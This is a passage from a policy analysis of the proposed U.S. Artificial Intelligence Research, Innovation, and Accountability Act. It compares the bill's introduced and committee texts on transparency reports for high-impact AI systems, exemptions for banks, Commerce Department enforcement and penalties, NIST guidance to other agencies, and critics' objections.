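Section 203 would not have required anyone to publish the transparency report. It would not have given a rejected tenant, for example, the right to see the landlord's report. Journalists could have requested reports under the Freedom of Information Act, but that law exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

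### Small companies and joint reports

Neither text exempts small businesses from Section 203. The introduced text exempts some small online platforms from its separate rule on generative AI notices, so the lack of a similar exemption here was evidently deliberate. Under the committee text, a small landlord could have avoided filing by qualifying as an end user.

The committee text also allows, but does not require, the Secretary to issue regulations letting several deployers of one system file a single report. This would have helped where, for example, a vendor operated a screening system and a landlord retrained it. Without such regulations, each deployer would have had to file separately.

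### Companies that follow another agency's rules

The largest exception in the committee text is for companies already under federal supervision. If a deployer or developer maintains risk-management policies in accordance with "any applicable rules, regulations, or supervisory guidance" from a relevant federal agency, the Secretary must deem it to comply with section 203. Read literally, this removes the duty to file. The introduced text instead requires the Secretary to start working with other agencies within 90 days of enactment to remove duplicate requirements, but it does not automatically excuse any company.

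Banks are an example of how far the exception could reach. When the committee voted, the main federal guidance on banks' use of models dated from 2011. Three banking agencies replaced it on April 17, 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which covers statistical models and AI but excludes generative AI and agentic AI (AI that can act on its own). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance in its *Model Risk Management* (2026) and withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

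Suppose a bank with $100 billion in assets uses a conventional machine-learning model to decide credit card applications. It validates the model before first use, compares the model's predictions with what borrowers later do, and monitors it for deterioration, as the 2026 guidance recommends. Under the committee text, the Secretary would have had to treat the bank as compliant even if it never filed a transparency report.

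That result is hard to justify, because the guidance has a different aim. The Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and a model that wrongly rejects good applicants may cost a bank very little. The guidance is also unenforceable. A bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for ignoring it, though regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law. A bank could therefore have avoided a binding reporting duty by following voluntary guidance.

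The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, so a smaller bank might have had to argue that the guidance was "applicable" to it. A bank that used a chatbot to assess loan applications could not have relied on the guidance, because it excludes generative AI.

Such a bank might have pointed to *Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework for bank examiners that the OCC issued on November 4, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the OCC's new term for AI. The OCC (2026) describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems and includes credit decisions in its scope. But *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the framework does not establish supervisory expectations for banks. It is doubtful that a bank can maintain policies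 "in accordance with" a framework that sets no expectations for banks.

The committee text does not require a company to notify the Secretary that it is relying on this exception, or to prove that it qualifies. If a bank had filed nothing, the Commerce Department could not have told from its own records whether the bank was exempt, had decided that its system was not high-impact, or had ignored the law.

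## What the Commerce Department would have done

Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce would have made deployers file their transparency reports. NIST, an agency within the department, would have advised other federal agencies on how to oversee high-impact systems in their own fields.

### From discovery to enforcement

Section 203 sets out nearly the same procedure in both texts:

1. The Secretary learns that a deployer has violated the section.
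2. The Secretary immediately notifies the deployer and orders it to submit the report.
3. The deployer has 15 days from the notification to submit it.
4. If the deployer misses that deadline, the Secretary may take enforcement action under section 208.

The department's first and hardest step would have been determining which systems were high-impact. Deployers would have classified their own systems, so the department would have had no list of companies that owed a report. To establish a violation, the Secretary would also have had to show that the system was high-impact, which under the committee text often meant showing that it violated a federal right. Commerce officials might have had to judge whether a landlord's software violated the Fair Housing Act, a question that normally falls to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), the Justice Department and the courts.

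The introduced text, in the Congressional Record, gives the Secretary no express power to investigate. The committee text, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act* (2024), adds that power. The Secretary could have opened an investigation unprompted or after a complaint from a deployer, a developer or any third party, including a rejected applicant. But section 208 does not mention subpoenas, inspections or demands for documents, so the Secretary might have had little evidence if a company declined to answer questions.

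A deployer that filed within the 15 days would apparently have avoided any penalty, however late its report was. A landlord could have screened tenants with an AI system for three years without reporting, received a notice, filed on the fourteenth day and owed nothing. Section 203 would not have required the landlord to stop using the system in the meantime.

The Secretary's duty after the deadline is less clear. Under section 203 the Secretary "may" act, but under section 208 the Secretary "shall" take one of the listed actions if the deployer has not done enough to fix the problem. Each listed action is optional, so the Secretary could probably have taken no action on a violation.

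### The size of the penalty

In both texts, the penalty for each violation is either a sum of up to $300,000 or twice a base value, whichever is greater. In the introduced text, the base is the value of "the transaction" behind the violation, while in the committee text it is the value of the AI product deployed.

The committee's base is easier to apply. As the Future of Life Institute pointed out about the introduced text, not every violation involves a transaction, and failing to file a report usually doesn't. Every violation of section 203 does involve a system. The sums under the committee text work out as follows:

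| Value of the AI product deployed | Twice that value | Maximum penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| $2 million | $4 million | $4 million |

The doubled value applies once the product is worth more than $150,000. But the committee text does not explain how to value a product. A landlord who pays $40,000 a year for screening software could argue that it is worth $40,000, while the Secretary might count every year of the contract. An employer that built its own résumé ranker has no purchase price to cite.

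The wording also compares a ceiling with an exact sum. Under a literal reading, the Secretary could not have fined the deployer of the $100,000 product less than $200,000, and the penalty for the $2 million product would have been exactly $4 million. The drafters probably meant both amounts to be maximums. That reading fits better with Section 208, which also lets the Secretary write regulations that set penalty levels according to the seriousness of the violation, the violator's culpability and its record of cooperation.

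The texts also do not explain how to count violations. The Future of Life Institute asked whether a company that skipped a required assessment would have committed one violation or one for every missing item. Transparency reports raise the same question. A company that missed three annual reports on each of two systems might have committed six violations, or more if ignoring the Secretary's orders counted separately.

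The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024) that penalties under the committee text would raise between zero and $500,000 in total from 2025 to 2034. A single maximum penalty for the $2 million product would have been eight times the top of that range. The office did not give its reasons, but a procedure that lets violators avoid a penalty by filing late would produce few penalties.

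The same estimate found that the bill contained no mandates on state, local or tribal governments. This is surprising, because the bill required any "entity" that deploys a high-impact system to report, and the committee had just added government services to the list of goods. The finding leaves some doubt about whether the Secretary could have penalized a state agency whose software decided who received benefits.

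### Limits on the Secretary's powers

Section 203 gives the Secretary no power to approve or reject a system on the basis of its report. A deployer could have filed a complete and honest account of a system that often rejected the wrong people, and it would have met its duty under the section. The other powers differ between the two texts:

| Measure | Introduced text | Committee text |
|---|---|---|
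| Penalty on the deployer of a high-impact system | Yes | Yes |
| Ban after an intentional violation | Critical-impact systems only | Systems in either tier |
| Court injunction | Only for breaches of the upper tier's certification rules | Same |
| Express power to investigate | No | Yes |
| Penalty on the developer of a high-impact system | No | No |

Under the introduced text, an intentional violation by the deployer of a high-impact system is one of the events that trigger the Secretary's power to ban deployment, but that power covers only critical-impact systems. Adam Thierer overlooked this limit in a 2023 paper for the R Street Institute, where he wrote that Commerce could stop noncompliant providers of high-impact systems from deploying them. The committee text later gave the Secretary that power, but it does not specify how long a ban could last, or whether it would cover only the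 system at issue or every high-impact system the company used.

The Future of Life Institute doubted that the Secretary could ever prove intent, since the evidence would usually be in a company's internal documents. That objection is weaker for the lower tier, because a company that still filed nothing after receiving a notice and an order could not plausibly claim it forgot. But it could claim it believed its system was not high-impact, and the vague definition would have made that claim hard to disprove.

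The limit on injunctions would have mattered most for a company willing to pay penalties. If the Secretary referred a case, the Attorney General could have sued to collect a penalty or to stop violations of the certification rules in section 207. Section 208 does not authorize a suit to force a deployer of a high-impact system to file its report or stop using the system. If a deployer had ignored a ban under the committee text, the bill's only express remedy would have been another penalty.

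The bill would have put even less pressure on developers of high-impact systems. They would have had to give their customers information for the report, but the penalty clause in both texts covers only deployers of high-impact systems and critical-impact AI organizations. In its summary of the introduced text, DLA Piper said developers would face enforcement after 15 days, but that procedure applies only to deployers. If a vendor had refused to describe its training data, the landlord who bought the software would still have had to file the report, and would have needed to pursue the vendor under their contract.

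### NIST's guidance to other agencies

NIST would have helped other agencies oversee high-impact systems, mainly those that companies and other nonfederal bodies use. The committee changed what NIST would have written and what the agencies would have been required to do with it.

| | Introduced text | Committee text |
|---|---|---|
| What NIST writes | Recommendations for each sector, within one year of enactment | Guidelines for federal agencies, within one year |
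| What each agency does | Replies within 90 days that it will adopt all, part or none of a recommendation | Writes its own oversight plan within two years of enactment, following the guidelines |
| Covered agencies | Any agency for which NIST develops a recommendation | 14 named departments and any other agency the Secretary adds |
| Updates | NIST revises its recommendations at least every two years | NIST and the agencies revise their documents at least every two years |

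Under the introduced text, an agency would have had to send a timetable if it accepted a recommendation in full or in part, and give reasons for any part it refused. The public could have obtained the recommendations and replies at a reasonable cost. This process closely resembles how the Department of Transportation answers safety recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot regulate. NIST likewise could not have made HUD regulate tenant screening, but HUD would have had to explain publicly why it declined.

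The committee text removed the option to refuse. Each agency would have had to write a plan and "shall follow" NIST's guidelines, but most of the plan's contents were optional. For example, an agency "may" include methods for evaluating a system's safety or the standard of performance it considers acceptable in its sector. The committee also dropped the requirement to make the documents public. An agency that wanted to do little could have written a minimal plan, whereas under the introduced text it would have had to defend a refusal.

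The 14 departments are the whole cabinet except the Defense Department. HUD, Labor, Education, and Health and Human Services are obvious choices because the tier covers housing, jobs, schooling and medical care. But the list omits the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII against private employers, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces fair-lending law. The Secretary could have added both. Without them, the plans would have missed much of the government's existing work on hiring and credit.

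Section 204 gives the agencies no new authority to regulate in either version of the bill, so they would have had to act under laws they already enforced. Neither version requires the Secretary to share transparency reports with them. HUD could have spent two years planning how to oversee tenant-screening software without seeing the reports on it that landlords had submitted to the Commerce Department.

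### Tracking by the White House budget office

Section 205 would have had OMB track the agencies' progress. Under the committee text, agencies would have had to submit their oversight plans to OMB and to congressional committees within two years of enactment. Starting the following February, each agency would have sent OMB a yearly report on how far it had carried out its plan. OMB would have named to Congress the agencies that had not reported by March 1. On April 1, it would have sent its comments on the reports to the agencies and Congress, but it could not have ordered an agency to do more.

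A drafting mistake makes this arrangement hard to apply as written. Section 205 defines an "agency oversight plan" by citing section 22B(b)(1), which the bill would have added to the law that governs NIST. But that provision covers NIST's guidelines, while section 204(b) of the bill covers the agencies' plans. Under a literal reading, each agency would have had to send OMB a copy of NIST's guidelines instead of its own plan.

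The mistake is probably left over from the introduced text, which correctly used the same citation to define a NIST recommendation. The two-year deadline in section 205 matches the deadline for the agencies' plans, so the intended meaning is clear enough, and correcting one citation would have fixed the problem.

The introduced text requires agencies to reply to "the Director" but doesn't specify which one. The section's heading refers to OMB, but DLA Piper and the Future of Life Institute both read it as the director of NIST. On that reading, NIST's director would have had to submit NIST's recommendations to himself. The committee text names the OMB director.

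### Transparency reports as evidence for standards

Both texts also require the Secretary to consider the transparency reports when issuing TEVV standards, the binding testing rules for the upper tier.

The provision lists the reports among sources of information "concerning critical-impact artificial intelligence systems", although they concern high-impact ones. Some systems could belong to both tiers, such as a hiring tool that identifies applicants' faces without their consent and rejects some of them. Reports on other systems could have helped indirectly, for instance by showing how lenders track a model's errors over time. The committee's version of the report might have been more useful for this purpose than the introduced version, because it emphasized methods of measuring risk.

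The same list includes "additional information" provided under section 203(a)(1)(B), which covers updated transparency reports. The drafters may have meant section 206(a)(3)(B), which lets the Secretary ask upper-tier deployers for additional information. Both texts use the same citation.

### Disputes over enforcement and early standards

Critics disagreed about whether the bill would have given Commerce too little power or too much. The three most detailed objections were all to the bill as introduced, before the committee rewrote it.

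In May 2024 the Future of Life Institute asked Congress to strengthen enforcement by removing the 15-day grace period, arguing that a company has no financial reason to comply until it receives a notice. It added that the companies concerned are mostly large and can afford lawyers to help them follow new laws. That is a fair description of the leading AI developers, but deployers in the lower tier would have included landlords, clinics and small employers, who might have misread a confusing definition in good faith. A grace period for first violations only would have protected them without letting a company wait for a notice every year.

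The Congressional Budget Office expected the added cost of reporting to be small, so companies would have saved little by waiting. A stronger motive might have been that they didn't want to tell a federal department their system could be violating people's rights.

The institute also proposed scaling the maximum penalty to a company's gross receipts, because $300,000 was about 0.00014% of Microsoft's annual revenue. The same penalty would matter more to a landlord with 6,000 apartments, for whom it would come to $50 per apartment. The committee kept the $300,000 figure. Its new base value makes the penalty grow with the value of the system, but a very large company using a cheap system would still have paid little. The institute also wanted the Secretary to be able to keep a critical-impact system off the market if its assessment revealed an unacceptable risk, but did not ask for the same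 power over high-impact systems. The committee text still forbids the Secretary to block a critical-impact system because of its report.

The Center for Data Innovation's *The AIRIA Bill Would Force the Commerce Department to Bite Off More* (2023) objected that Commerce would be setting standards too early. It argued that trust might mean fairness in criminal justice but reliability and safety in critical infrastructure, and that other agencies would have to settle such questions before Commerce could write technical standards.

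This is a good argument about the upper tier. Even under the committee text, Commerce's certification plan was due a year before the agencies' oversight plans, and the Secretary could issue a standard without waiting for those plans. The argument is much weaker against the lower tier, which had no binding technical standards and left each agency to work out what good oversight meant in its own sector. It also does not conflict with the institute's main demand, since Congress could have delayed the standards and still strictly enforced the duty to file a report.

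The introduced bill directed NIST to advise agencies on establishing "regulations, standards, guidelines", among other measures, so the high-impact tier could later have led to binding rules from other departments. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a Senate floor speech of November 28, Thune (2023) denied that the bill would rush the country into regulation and said high-impact systems would be subject "solely to transparency reporting requirements". That was roughly true of the duties the bill itself placed on deployers.

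Thierer preferred voluntary best practices. He worried that a department with limited experience of fast-moving technology markets might read the bill broadly and become a "de facto licensing regulator", adding certification requirements and threatening fines under ambiguous provisions. The introduced text gave little reason for this worry about high-impact systems, the lower tier, because Commerce could neither certify nor ban them. The committee text gave somewhat more reason, because the Secretary could have banned a high-impact system after an intentional violation, though a company could have avoided the ban by filing its report on time.
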